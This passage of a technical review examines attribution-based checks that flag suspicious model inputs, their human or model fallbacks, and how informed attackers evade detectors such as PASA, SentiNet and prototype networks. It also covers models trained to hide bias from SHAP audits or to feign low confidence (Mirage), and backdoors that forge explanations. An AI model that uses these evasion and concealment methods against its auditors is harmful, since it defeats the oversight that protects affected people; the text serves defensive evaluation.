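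However, the labels gave REX an advantage. In these tests, an explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible. The researchers labelled the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of explanations as bad, and REX received the faithfulness and stability measurements as inputs. They simulated plausibility judgments by comparing attributions with lists of relevant and irrelevant features. The high AUCs in this part of the study therefore show that REX can learn a definition of quality based partly on its inputs.

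A poor explanation also doesn't mean the prediction is wrong. If the main model is wrong on 2% of all cases and its errors are no more common among the 5% with poor explanations, sending those cases to a fallback with a 10% error rate raises the total error to 2.4%. A bank that must explain every loan decision might accept the extra errors to get better explanations, but the operator of a traffic filter has less reason to.

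### Handing the case to a person

Human review is a useful fallback mainly when the reviewer can get information the model lacks. An analyst who can look up a device's other connections might have recognised the covert beacons that all four types of filter missed, but a reviewer who sees only the record of one connection could not have. But at five minutes each, reviewing the 10,790 flags from the first example would take about 900 hours.

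Learning to defer takes into account how accurate the human expert is, whereas an ordinary attribution check considers only how unusual the attribution looks. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to an expert, using examples of the expert's past decisions. The classifier can then concentrate on cases where the expert is less accurate. If the classifier has a 20% chance of error on a case, the rule should pass it to an expert with a 10% chance of error but keep it if the expert's chance is 30%.

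The expert's past decisions may also poorly predict what they will do after a flag. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who used an AI system that withheld some of its predictions. Withholding reduced some of the harm from inaccurate AI advice. But when the system told clinicians that it had withheld a prediction, they missed more cases that needed treatment than they did without any AI. This affected only clinicians with no previous experience of AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A hospital should therefore measure its clinicians' error rate with the flag on the screen.

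The best recent evidence on whether showing reviewers the model's attributions helps them is discouraging. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, one of them a company's real fraud data. Reviewers saw the model's score and decided whether each case was a risk. The researchers randomly varied whether reviewers also saw attributions and, if so, which of eight kinds of Shapley value they saw.

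None of the eight kinds of attribution reliably improved accuracy. The estimated odds ratios for a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no effect, and they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm from any single kind. Reviewers' confidence rose more clearly. Conditional Shapley values made reviewers more confident (odds ratio 1.58) but not more accurate (0.99), and two other kinds had similar effects.

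In the study, reviewers were also much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth. The odds of a correct decision fell by about 80% with each one-unit increase in the model's error on the study's scale. Reviewers may have followed the bad score, or the cases may have been hard for everyone. Either way, a person's average accuracy is likely to overstate how well they will do on the main model's mistakes.

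The study did not use an attribution check to select these cases, so it doesn't directly measure how people handle flagged ones. A strange attribution could prompt a useful investigation, as when researchers traced the TTL shortcut to the machines on their campus network. But those researchers were investigating the model and its data, and they had time to inspect the network. For routine decisions, a company could test having reviewers make a first judgment from the case record before they see the score or the attributions.

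### Handing the case to another model

A fallback model makes sense when it is better than the main model on the flagged inputs but is worse on the rest or takes more compute to run. If it were better on every input and took no more compute, the system could use it for everything. One candidate is a simpler model that follows expert rules. Kumar's earthquake model that followed expert rules most closely was wrong about 33% of sites, compared with 17.5% for the main XGBoost model. It would be a useful fallback only if a check could pick out sites where the XGBoost model was wrong more often than the simpler model.

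Another possible fallback is a model hardened by adversarial training, which means training it on altered examples, but its strength can depend on which attacks were used to alter them. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences for a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. Adversarial training did relatively well when the training and test attacks matched. Under the C&W attack, it did worse than a defence that only adds random noise.

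A third option is to remove the suspect features and predict again. In the earlier example of the altered car, which the model called a cat, removing the 100 faint features would leave an output of 2.25 and the correct answer, "car". But the defender has to know which features the attacker changed. Removing the features that oppose the model's answer would make things worse here, because it would remove the strong feature and keep the attacker's changes.

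For classifiers that vote over random subsets of the features, *EnsembleSHAP* gives a lower bound on how many of the features an attacker alters will rank among the most important. Suppose an attacker alters five features and at least three are guaranteed to be in the top ten. Removing the top ten can still leave two altered features in place and discard seven unaltered ones. The guarantee doesn't cover the prediction made after removal, which could still be wrong.

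A model may also behave unpredictably when features are missing, so retraining it without them is safer. If such a filter handled the 10,790 flagged connections in the first example and had the error rates Atif and Ali found on their second network (missing 13% of attacks and flagging 27% of harmless connections), it would stop about 700 attacks and wrongly block about 2,700 harmless connections.

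Dong and colleagues combine detection, removal and retraining in one system. Each radio signal has 128 points in time, and the main network assigns it to one of 11 types. Their defence works as follows:

1. A separate neural network examines the raw signal and decides whether someone has altered it.
2. If not, the main network classifies the signal.
3. If so, the system uses a set of 330 attacked signals whose correct types it knows. It estimates Shapley values for the correct type and adds them up at each point in time.
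4. It removes the points with the most negative totals from the flagged signals and from a small set of attacked training signals.
5. It retrains the main network on the shortened training signals, and the retrained network classifies the flagged ones.

The defender needs the known signals because it can't tell which points count against the correct answer without knowing that answer. The system then removes the same points from every flagged signal, which assumes that the attacker treats known and unknown signals alike. That assumption fails if the attacker varies the attack or doesn't attack the known signals.

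At the strongest setting in simulations, the defence raised accuracy over the unprotected network by about 25% under FGSM, 51% under BIM and 34% under PGD. It also clearly outperformed a version that retrained the network without removing any points. This supports removing points, but a comparison with removing the same number at random would have better tested the Shapley values.

The detector wrongly flagged about 3% of unaltered signals. If only one signal in a thousand were attacked, about 97% of flagged signals would be unaltered, even if the detector caught every attack. The fallback's performance would then depend largely on the retrained network's accuracy on unaltered signals. Dong and colleagues calculate the whole system's accuracy with the same weighted sum as above, but the result applies to everyday use only if the test has a realistic share of attacks.

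### Repairing the explanation instead of the prediction

Some systems called selective or deferring leave the prediction alone and replace only its explanation. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, start with a neural network that estimates a model's attributions quickly. A second measure predicts where these cheap attributions will be poor. One version of the measure trains the fast network 20 times with different random seeds and checks how much the results disagree. For the doubtful cases, the system computes a slower estimate by sampling and takes a weighted average of the two:

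$$\phi=\lambda\,\phi_{\text{cheap}}+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}$$

For example, if the low-compute attribution for TTL is 0.30, the sampled one is 0.50 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, the weighted average is 0.45. The researchers choose $\lambda$ separately for groups of cases with similar uncertainty, to bring the average as close as possible to a more thorough estimate.

Their measures were good at identifying which low-compute attributions were reliable. On an income dataset, the mean squared error was 0.014 over all cases and below 0.003 for the half rated most reliable. On a dataset of toxic text, the same selection reduced the error from 0.032 to below 0.007. An attribution check could use this method to recompute doubtful attributions before deciding whether to flag a case. This would reduce false alarms caused by noise, but a flagged prediction would still need a separate fallback.

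In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) use a model's uncertainty to decide how much computation to spend on explaining each prediction. Before computing any attribution, they measure how much the prediction varies across, for example, the trees in a random forest. Uncertain cases either go to an attribution method that needs more computation or get no explanation. The table shows the results when they added noise to the inputs and withheld explanations for the most uncertain half. An explanation counts as stable if the noise leaves its ranking of the features largely unchanged. The middle column is calculated from the figures they report.

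| Dataset | Stable explanations, all cases | Stable explanations, cases kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% |
| Rice | 88% | 100% |

Withholding explanations when the model is least certain saves computation and spares users some misleading ones. Doing this in an attribution check would be dangerous, because the check would skip those uncertain cases. A system that withholds attributions should treat a missing one as a reason to flag the case.

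### Few tests cover the whole system

There is very little evidence on how well an attribution check and its fallback work together. The studies closest to such a test each leave out an essential part:

| Study | Do feature attributions trigger the flag? | Does a fallback answer the flagged cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Kronenberger and Haselhoff | No, predicted attributes do | No |
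| Stradiotti and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Dong and colleagues | No, a separate network does | Yes |

None of the four papers reports an attack designed to get past its own check, so even their combined results would not show how the system performs against an informed attacker. A full test would run the main model, the check and the fallback on the same stream of cases, with a realistic share of bad inputs. It would then compare the combined system's total error with that of the main model alone and of the fallback alone. It should also include a version that flags the same number of cases using the main model's top probability, since any benefit might come mostly from the fallback rather than from the attributions.

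### Shared errors and deliberate misuse

A fallback can perform very well in ordinary tests and still fail on the cases the check flags. Suppose a second filter has an overall error rate of only 3%, but it was trained on the same data as the main model and repeats three-quarters of that model's mistakes on the flagged cases. The main model is wrong on 20% of those cases, so the second filter is wrong on at least 15%. The system's total error is then at least 1.75%, rather than the 1.15% calculated from the 3% figure. If both filters rely on TTL, the system can still give wrong answers even when the check flags the right connections.

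An attacker can also try to choose which model answers. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that send each case to one of several models or experts. It describes two attacks, both by an attacker who can calculate how small changes to an input affect the routing rule.

| What the attacker seeks | How it does harm |
|---|---|
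| Any choice other than the best model or expert | The system makes more mistakes |
| One particular model or expert | The chosen expert gets extra work, and extra income if paid by the case |

Montreuil and colleagues found that both attacks could seriously reduce performance. Their defence trains the routing rule to choose well among models and experts even after the most damaging small change to the input. It protects only that choice, so the models and experts need separate protection.

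An attribution check gives attackers a similar opening. Suppose a particular change to an input would fool the main model 2% of the time and the fallback 30% of the time. An attacker who can make the attribution look strange gains by setting off the alarm, because the input then goes to the fallback. A higher detection rate would therefore help the attacker.

Attackers can also overwhelm the reviewers. A team that can review only 2,000 of the 10,790 flagged connections, picked at random, will see about 148 of the 800 flagged attacks. If the rest pass automatically, the effective detection rate falls from 80% to 15%. Blocking the rest would stop the attacks but also cut off thousands of ordinary users. An attacker can make either problem worse by flooding the system with strange but harmless traffic. The operator needs to choose a rule for the overflow in advance and count its errors in the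 system's total.

The institution that runs the system can abuse it too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shahin Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows how an institution could deny people a service while claiming that its model is uncertain about them. The paper's attack, Mirage, trains the model to report low confidence for a chosen group while keeping its predictions accurate. Suppose a lender gives no decision when its model's confidence is below 70%. If the model is right about 95% of applicants from one district but reports only 60% confidence for them, the lender can turn the whole district away without its accuracy figures showing anything wrong.

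As a defence, Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a reference dataset. In this example the audit would find a gap of 35 percentage points if the dataset included enough people from the district. The lender must also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the reported confidence came from the model in use, without revealing the model.

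An attribution check would give a dishonest lender another excuse. The lender could choose background data that make the district's attributions look unusual, or set a lower threshold for that district. Neither would change the model's confidence, so an audit of confidence would find nothing. A regulator would have to compare how often the check flags each group with how often the main model is wrong about its members.

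## Testing the check against an adversary who knows it

Fidel, Yang, Sharma and their colleagues, along with Ko and Lim, did not test their detectors against adaptive adversaries. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner used adaptive attacks against ten detectors and evaded all ten. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, showed that one altered image can both fool a classifier and produce an explanation the attacker chose. Given these results, anyone who claims an attribution check is robust needs to show that they seriously tried to break it.

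### What a fair test requires

In a fair test, the attacker has full access to the model, the check and its threshold. Real attackers often know less, but they can sometimes succeed by designing their attack on a copy of the model. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the attacker trained a copy on different data, and 90% of the images designed to fool the copy also fooled the original. A check that withstands an attacker with full access should also withstand one who knows less, so the full-access test is the most useful one to pass.

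An attack succeeds only if the same input fools the model and passes the check. Suppose 80 of 100 altered connections fool a traffic filter and 50 pass its check. As few as 30 may do both, so the two figures alone don't show how many attacks succeed. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives.

The attack also has to target the score the check compares with its threshold. One of the ten detectors ran the network repeatedly with random neurons switched off and flagged images whose predictions varied too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack took the obvious approach, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images, so it would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. Their second attack used an objective better suited to this detector and succeeded 98% of the time.

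Results on a single dataset can mislead too. Another of the ten detectors was the most effective on handwritten digits but useless on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where it rated the altered image as more normal than the original 80% of the time.

### PASA, a check based on added noise

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, combined an attribution check with a check on the model's output. PASA, short for prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis, adds random noise to an input and measures two changes:

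$$\delta_1=\lVert Z(x')-Z(x)\rVert_1,\qquad \delta_2=\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x')-\mathrm{IG}(x)\rVert_1$$

Here $x'$ is the noisy copy of the input $x$, $Z$ gives the model's raw class scores (logits), and IG gives the attributions from integrated gradients. Each formula adds up the absolute changes. If noise moves three class scores from (8, 2, 1) to (6, 3, 1), then $\delta_1$ is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3.

On handwritten digits, noise changes the model's response to altered images more than to ordinary ones. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, it changes the response to altered images less, so PASA has to flag images whose response is unusually stable. The researchers argue that attacks push photographs far into regions with no training data, where a little noise makes no difference, while ordinary photographs lie close to a boundary between classes.

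The method's thresholds were set using ordinary inputs only. But its noise level was chosen by testing which level detected attacks best, so the method depends on some examples of attacks.

The paper also describes the final rule in two incompatible ways. In one version, PASA flags an input if either change is abnormal, so an attacker has to control both. In the other, PASA flags an input only if both changes are abnormal, so controlling one is enough.

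The first tests used attackers who knew the classifier but not PASA. The table gives the average AUC over 14 combinations of attack and strength. The middle column shows results for the one-number version of Yang and colleagues' detector, which measures how widely the attributions are spread. The attributions here were computed with integrated gradients.

| Images and network | PASA | Spread of attributions | Best other rival |
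|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

PASA also did well on network traffic, with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for five attacks on a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. Those attacks could change any feature, so some of the altered records may not be possible in real traffic. The paper gives two different accuracies for the filter, 99.04% and 80.18%.

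### PASA against an informed attacker

Bhusal and colleagues then used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the ResNet classifier to test PASA against attackers who knew about it. The attackers altered each image so that the classifier would mislabel it, while keeping the attributions, the class scores or both close to those of the original image. Every altered image fooled the classifier.

| What the attacker imitated | AUC of PASA | Estimated detection at 1% false positives | Attacker's time per image |
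|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | 72% | 0.065 seconds |
| Attributions | 0.75 | 8% | 26.21 seconds |
| Class scores | 0.76 | 9% | 0.32 seconds |
| Both | 0.69 | 5% | 28.33 seconds |

The paper gives only AUCs for this test. The detection rates in the table are rough estimates from the formula

$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})+\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})\right)$$

which holds if the scores of ordinary and altered images follow bell curves with the same spread. $\Phi$ is the same function as in the earlier AUC formula, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

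The true rates could be higher or lower. When an attacker unaware of the check used the C&W attack on the VGG network, PASA's AUC was 0.82. The formula would give a detection rate of 15%, but the measured rate was 6.8%.

A detection rate of 5% would make the check nearly useless for rare attacks. In the earlier example of a million connections with 1,000 attacks, the check would flag 50 of the attacks and 9,990 ordinary connections, so only about one flag in 200 would mark a real attack.

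Bhusal and colleagues describe PASA's performance against this attacker as robust and competitive. On the same images, it did outperform the other four detectors, whose AUCs ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. MagNet's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.51, even though the attack was designed for PASA. But all five detectors were weak against this attack, and even PASA may be too weak to use.

Bhusal and colleagues argue that the check is robust mainly because the attacker failed to copy the original attributions. The maps for the altered and unaltered images overlapped by 43% on average, measured as the area both maps highlight divided by the area at least one highlights. If each map highlights 100 pixels and they share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The researchers see the remaining difference as a real obstacle for the attacker, who wants to change the label while keeping the attributions the same.

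PASA measures how much an image's attributions change under noise. It never sees the original image, so it can't compare the attributions with the original's. A car that the model calls a cat could therefore pass even if its attributions looked nothing like the original car's, as long as noise changed them by a normal amount. The attacker tried to match the original's attributions, which is harder than the check requires, and didn't directly target the score that PASA uses. An attack on that score might lower the AUC further, but someone would have to run it to find out by how much.

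The attack times don't offer much comfort either. Imitating both the attributions and the class scores took more than 400 times as long as an ordinary attack, but imitating the class scores alone took only five times as long and had most of the effect. A formula in the paper suggests why. For a network with one layer, weights $w$ and baseline $u$, integrated gradients gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\bigl[F(x)-F(u)\bigr]\,\frac{w_i(x_i-u_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-u_j)}$$

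A feature that supplies 30% of the weighted deviation from the baseline gets 30% of the change in output. The attributions therefore scale with the output, so an attacker who controls how the output responds to noise also partly controls how the attributions respond. If something similar holds in deeper networks, PASA's two measurements are much less independent than they look.

The adaptive test also used only one dataset and one network, the pairing on which PASA had its best average AUC. Even there, its AUC was only 0.59 against a standard attack that limits the overall size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. An attacker who knew this could choose that attack. The paper gives no success rate with this AUC, so it is unclear how many of those images fooled the classifier.

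### SentiNet and attackers who control only a patch

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, studied attackers who can change only one small region of an image but want to reuse the same change everywhere. An example is a printed sticker that makes a classifier see a toaster in any scene. Their check, SentiNet, works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction, using an attribution method called Grad-CAM.
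2. Cut out the most influential region, leaving out areas that also support other likely classes.
3. Paste the region onto 100 ordinary images and count how many take on the suspicious label.
4. Paste a patch of random noise with the same shape onto those images and record the model's average confidence.
5. Flag the input if both numbers are unusually high compared with those from ordinary inputs.

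The check includes a noise patch because a large region can change predictions just by covering the object underneath. If the model stays confident with noise in the same position, the region's content must be what changes the predictions.

When attackers didn't know about the check, SentiNet caught 98.5% of stickers covering about a quarter of the image and wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary images. In a video of a banana, it caught 93.7% of the frames with a printed sticker beside the banana and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the frames without one.

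The adaptive tests gave the attacker full knowledge of SentiNet. The table lists the ones with experimental results.

| What the attacker could change | What the attacker sought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | A particular heatmap | The heatmap looked identical to the target |
| One patch | A heatmap centred somewhere else | The heatmap stayed near the patch |
| One patch | A wrong label and a heatmap that misses the patch | Both goals met in about 10% of cases |
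| A partly transparent patch over more than 35% of the image | A wrong label and a normal final score | The score passed, with about 90% of attacks still fooling the model |

The first two rows show that SentiNet's protection comes from confining the attacker to a patch. An attacker who can change every pixel can easily manipulate Grad-CAM, but one confined to a patch can't hide it from the heatmap without weakening its effect on the model. The last row shows how much this protection depends on the patch being small.

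The 10% figure is an average over the 40 patches that Chou and colleagues made for each balance between the two goals, but a real attacker would pick the best patch. It is also not the success rate against the whole system, because they counted a patch as hidden if less than half of it overlapped the heatmap, without running the remaining steps of SentiNet. The full check might still catch some hidden patches and miss some visible ones.

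The researchers argued that attacks on several other parts of SentiNet would be difficult or infeasible, but they did not try any. They also acknowledged that a patch made for a single image could cause trouble, because the third step relies on the patch working on many images. Someone trying to get one forged document past a scanner doesn't need a reusable patch.

SentiNet is also meant to protect models that an attacker has tampered with before deployment, but restricting the attacker to a patch gives less protection in this case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) describes models with hidden triggers that change both the prediction and its explanation. The attacker trains the model to produce a normal-looking explanation when the trigger is present, so the explanation no longer has to come from the pixels in the patch.

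### A network that compares images with prototypes

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection*, explained predictions with example pictures instead of feature attributions. Their classifier, a bag-of-words network, compares an image's features with a set of stored "visual words" and predicts a class from the matches. An image generator makes a picture for each visual word to serve as a prototype of its class.

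The detector finds the visual word that responds most strongly to the input, then uses a second neural network to compare that word's picture with the input. If an altered image of a car activates a visual word that depicts a cat, the network compares the car with the cat and should flag the mismatch.

The researchers tested two kinds of informed attacker:

| What the attacker knew | What the attacker sought | Result |
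|---|---|---|
| The classifier and the detection strategy | A wrong label with internal features close to the original's | AUC of 0.96–0.97 on three datasets |
| The classifier, the image generator and the detector | A wrong label and a passing score from the detector | The stronger of two attacks passed the detector 100% of the time on two datasets |
| The same, after the researchers had trained the detector on such attacks | The same | The stronger attack passed 8% of the time on digits and 27% on clothing |

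The first result is less impressive than it looks because the attacker didn't target the detector's score. As in the PASA test, the attacker imitated the original input, this time by trying to keep the classifier's internal features the same. The classifier computes its label from those features, so preserving them makes the label harder to change. It also doesn't directly target the detector, which compares two pictures and doesn't measure the features. The attack still fooled the classifier 99.95% of the time on CIFAR-10, so the detector wasn't just catching failed attacks.

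When the attacker did target that score, the protection disappeared. The design still forced a contradiction between the input and the prototype, but a neural network had to detect it, and the attacker could make that network miss it. Success also depended on the strength of the attack. With the same full access, a one-step attack passed the detector 0% of the time on digits and 2.8% on clothing.

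Training the detector on attacks clearly helped it catch more of them. But the published comparison covers only digits and clothing, the two simplest datasets in the study, and gives no false positive rate for the retrained detector. It may catch more attacks simply because it flags more inputs of every kind, including legitimate ones.

### Can attributions be hard to forge?

One argument for attribution checks starts from the fact that Shapley values and integrated gradients add up to the output minus its baseline, a property also called completeness. If $x'$ is now the altered version of $x$, then

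$$\sum_i|\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)|\;\ge\;|f(x')-f(x)|$$

An attack that raises the probability of "harmless" from 0.1 to 0.9 must therefore change the attributions for that output by at least 0.8 in total. Bhusal and colleagues cite earlier work on completeness to explain why their attacker couldn't reproduce the original attributions.

The inequality is correct, but it protects less than it seems to, because the check has no access to the original connection and has to compare the altered one with ordinary harmless connections. With a baseline of 0.5, the attributions add up to 0.4 for both an ordinary connection and an altered one if each has an output of 0.9. Completeness therefore doesn't stop the attacker from matching the ordinary pattern.

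The inequality is even weaker if the check computes attributions for whichever class the model predicts. With the same baseline, the attributions add up to 0.4 for both a "malicious" verdict at 0.9 and a "harmless" verdict at 0.9, so the total need not change if the verdict flips.

Randomness is a more promising obstacle. Of the ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner considered only one not completely broken, and it works by randomly switching off neurons. To beat it on CIFAR-10, they had to make changes to the images that worked whichever neurons were off. These changes were about five times as large as usual, though still invisible to a person.

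Randomizing the check also gives an attacker a reason to resubmit the same input. If an input has a 10% chance of passing and the attacker submits it ten times, with new random draws each time, the chance that at least one attempt passes is about 65%. An operator can reduce this risk by limiting repeated submissions. Fixing the random seed makes resubmitting the same input useless, but an attacker who learns the seed can predict the draws.

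Whether the computing time deters an attacker depends on how many different inputs the attacker needs. One processor would take about 328 days to produce a million at 28.33 seconds each. A thief preparing one fraudulent payment would barely notice the delay, and someone making a reusable sticker would have to run the computation only once.

Restricting what the attacker can change may help the most. Suppose a filter uses a linear model, so changing one feature doesn't affect the other features' attributions. The filter adds up four attributions and classifies a connection as malicious if the total is above zero. A malicious connection has an attribution of 1 for every feature, and the check flags any attribution outside the range from −2 to 2.

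| Features the attacker controls | Attribution each one needs for a "harmless" verdict | Can the connection pass the check? |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Below 0 | Yes |
| Two | Below −1 | Yes |
| One | Below −3 | No |

An attacker who controls one feature could fool the filter but would set off the check. With two features, the attacker can spread the change thinly enough to pass the check. Stopping the attacker therefore requires both the check and the restriction to one feature.

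Traffic filtering naturally restricts attackers in this way, because an attack must still work and produce valid packets. Developers need to test against an attacker who searches only among valid records, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues left to future work. The test should let the attacker change some fields, because senders can often add or delay packets without breaking any protocol.

### Why a failed attack is not a guarantee

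Attributions may not provide security by themselves, because an attacker who has the input and the model can compute them too. The check fails if even one allowed change to the input produces a wrong label with ordinary attributions. A failed attack doesn't show that no such change exists, since the search may have been too weak to find it. Carlini and Wagner found no property that reliably separates altered images from natural ones once the attacker accounts for it.

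A proof could settle whether an adversary can evade the check on a particular model, but only if it proves the right kind of robustness. In a 2024 survey, Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the same words for different kinds. One kind requires the explanation to stay stable when a small change leaves the prediction alone. An attribution check needs a guarantee that no small change can produce a wrong prediction with a normal-looking explanation. A model could fully meet the first requirement and still fail the second. Noppel and Wressnegger list what guarantees are possible as the most pressing question in the field.

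The guarantee in *EnsembleSHAP* shows that some proofs are possible, at least for one kind of classifier. But a check would still have to detect that the altered features near the top of the ranking don't belong there.

Using several attribution methods together might make forgery harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest this defence because they found that an input designed to mislead one type of explanation often fails to mislead another. But an attacker who knows the combination can target every method in it, so this result mainly applies to attackers who know only part of it. Combining methods may also increase false alarms, since LIME and SHAP can disagree sharply on the same unaltered connection.

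Noppel proposes another defence, extending adversarial training to include inputs designed to forge the model's explanations. This could make explanations more stable, but it improves a check only if the attacks that still succeed also become easier to distinguish from ordinary inputs.

### Detector-aware testing in 2026

*GraphRectify* is an example of how testing has improved, although its detector uses a network's internal features and not attributions. It tests the detector on three image datasets and three pairings of networks, using four attacks that each target the classifier and the detector together. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%, and the detector had an average AUC of 0.877.

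That is much better than PASA's 0.69, but the tests used different attacks and limits, so we can't tell from these figures which detector is stronger. The detector's practical performance is also unclear because the published results don't include its detection rate at a low false positive rate. At a fixed threshold, it was 70.8% accurate. If half the test images were altered, that could mean it caught 43% of attacks with 1% false positives, or 90% with 48% false positives.

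The detection results also suggest that stronger attacks may exist. The average AUC was 0.836 under the one-step attack and between 0.874 and 0.912 under the three many-step attacks. A many-step attack that works well should evade the detector at least as well as a one-step attack. The many-step attacks may have put too much weight on fooling the classifier, since the researchers weighted that goal and evading the detector equally in every experiment. The one-step attack may also have produced more images that failed to fool the classifier and were harder to detect for that reason. Counting only images that fooled the classifier would help separate these explanations.

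### A checklist for judging a robustness claim

The table applies the main requirements of a fair test to the four detectors. The answers concern only the tests with informed attackers.

| Question | Bhusal and colleagues | Chou and colleagues | Nakka and Salzmann | *GraphRectify* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker have full access to the check? | Yes | Yes | In the second test | Yes |
| Did the attack aim at the check's own score? | No | Mostly at the heatmap | In the second test | Yes |
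| Does the paper count inputs that fooled the model and passed the whole check? | No, it gives AUCs | Only for large patches | It gives the share that passed the detector | No, it gives AUCs and accuracy |
| Does it give detection at 1% false positives? | No | No | No | No |
| How many datasets did it use? | One | One | Three, then two | Three |

A team that wants to use a check should also ask:

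1. Did longer and stronger attacks do better than short, simple ones? If not, the attack may be faulty.
2. Did the researchers attack every part of the check, or only argue that some parts would be hard to attack?
3. Did they choose the best attack for each input, or average over good and bad ones?
4. If they retrained the check on attacks, did they then design a new attack against the retrained version and measure its false positives again?
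5. Does the result depend on a restriction, such as a small patch or a limit on each pixel? Would a real attacker have to respect it?
6. Can an attacker submit the same input repeatedly, or reuse one successful change many times?
7. Does a simpler check, using the original features or the model's confidence, survive the same attacker equally well?
8. Did the test include the fallback and count the errors of the whole system?

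## Guarding the check when the model's owner may cheat

An attacker who alters an input can't change the model or the check. A company under audit has more control, because it supplies the model and often the background data or the finished explanation too. A lender that wants to hide its model's reliance on gender can prepare all of these in advance, without altering anyone's loan application.

A cheating owner also undermines any check that takes the model's usual attributions as its standard, because misleading attributions would then count as normal.

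*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical audit. The auditor finds that a model favours one group. The company replies that the model doesn't use group membership, only acceptable features that happen to correlate with it. The auditor decides to test this claim with Shapley values, but for privacy reasons the company hands over only a sample of its records.

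Researchers have built models whose SHAP and LIME explanations hide what drives their decisions (*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2026). A company can also hide a sensitive feature's influence by choosing which background sample is used to compute the attributions. In Laberge and colleagues' experiments, this cut the feature's attribution by up to 90%. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample at random from the company's full records or by collecting data independently.

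A company that computes the explanation itself could also report false numbers. *ExpProof* (2025) counters this with a cryptographic proof that the company computed the explanation correctly from the model in use. *ExpProof* acknowledges that the proof doesn't help if the company trained the model to produce innocent-looking explanations.

### The trouble with unrealistic queries

When SHAP and LIME fill in features independently, they may query a loan model about a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. The model's output on such an input can be misleading without affecting any real decision. El-Mahmoud and colleagues' theorem suggests using an explainer that never queries impossible inputs, because the model's behaviour on them then can't affect the explanation.

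Combining explainers doesn't remove the weakness. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) found combinations of LIME and SHAP that revealed bias substantially better than the original methods. But both methods can produce unrealistic queries, so a model that misleads one may well mislead the combination.

### CAD-Detect and CAD-Defend

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for models that behave differently on an explainer's queries than on real records. Their method, CAD-Detect, needs only the model's final decisions:

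1. The auditor collects real records, gets the model's decision on each, and sets some aside as a reference set.
2. For each remaining record, the auditor finds the nearest neighbours in the reference set and scores how well the model's decision fits theirs.
3. The auditor scores the artificial records that LIME or SHAP generates in the same way.
4. If the artificial records fit their neighbours much less well than the real ones do, the auditor flags the model.

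The score for one record is

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}}$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours with the opposite one. Suppose the model approves an applicant whose approved neighbours are at a distance of 0.8 and whose rejected neighbours are at 0.2. The score is 0.2, which is suspiciously low.

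CAD-Detect compares the two sets of scores using the areas under their cumulative distributions. Over the full range from 0 to 1, this amounts to subtracting the average score of the artificial records from that of the real ones. If the real records average 0.90 and the artificial ones average 0.70, the difference is 0.20.

Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS (records used to predict reoffending), German Credit, and Communities and Crime. For each dataset, they compared a model in which nothing was hidden with one or two whose use of a sensitive feature was concealed. The table gives the differences.

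| Dataset | LIME, nothing hidden | LIME, feature hidden | SHAP, nothing hidden | SHAP, feature hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

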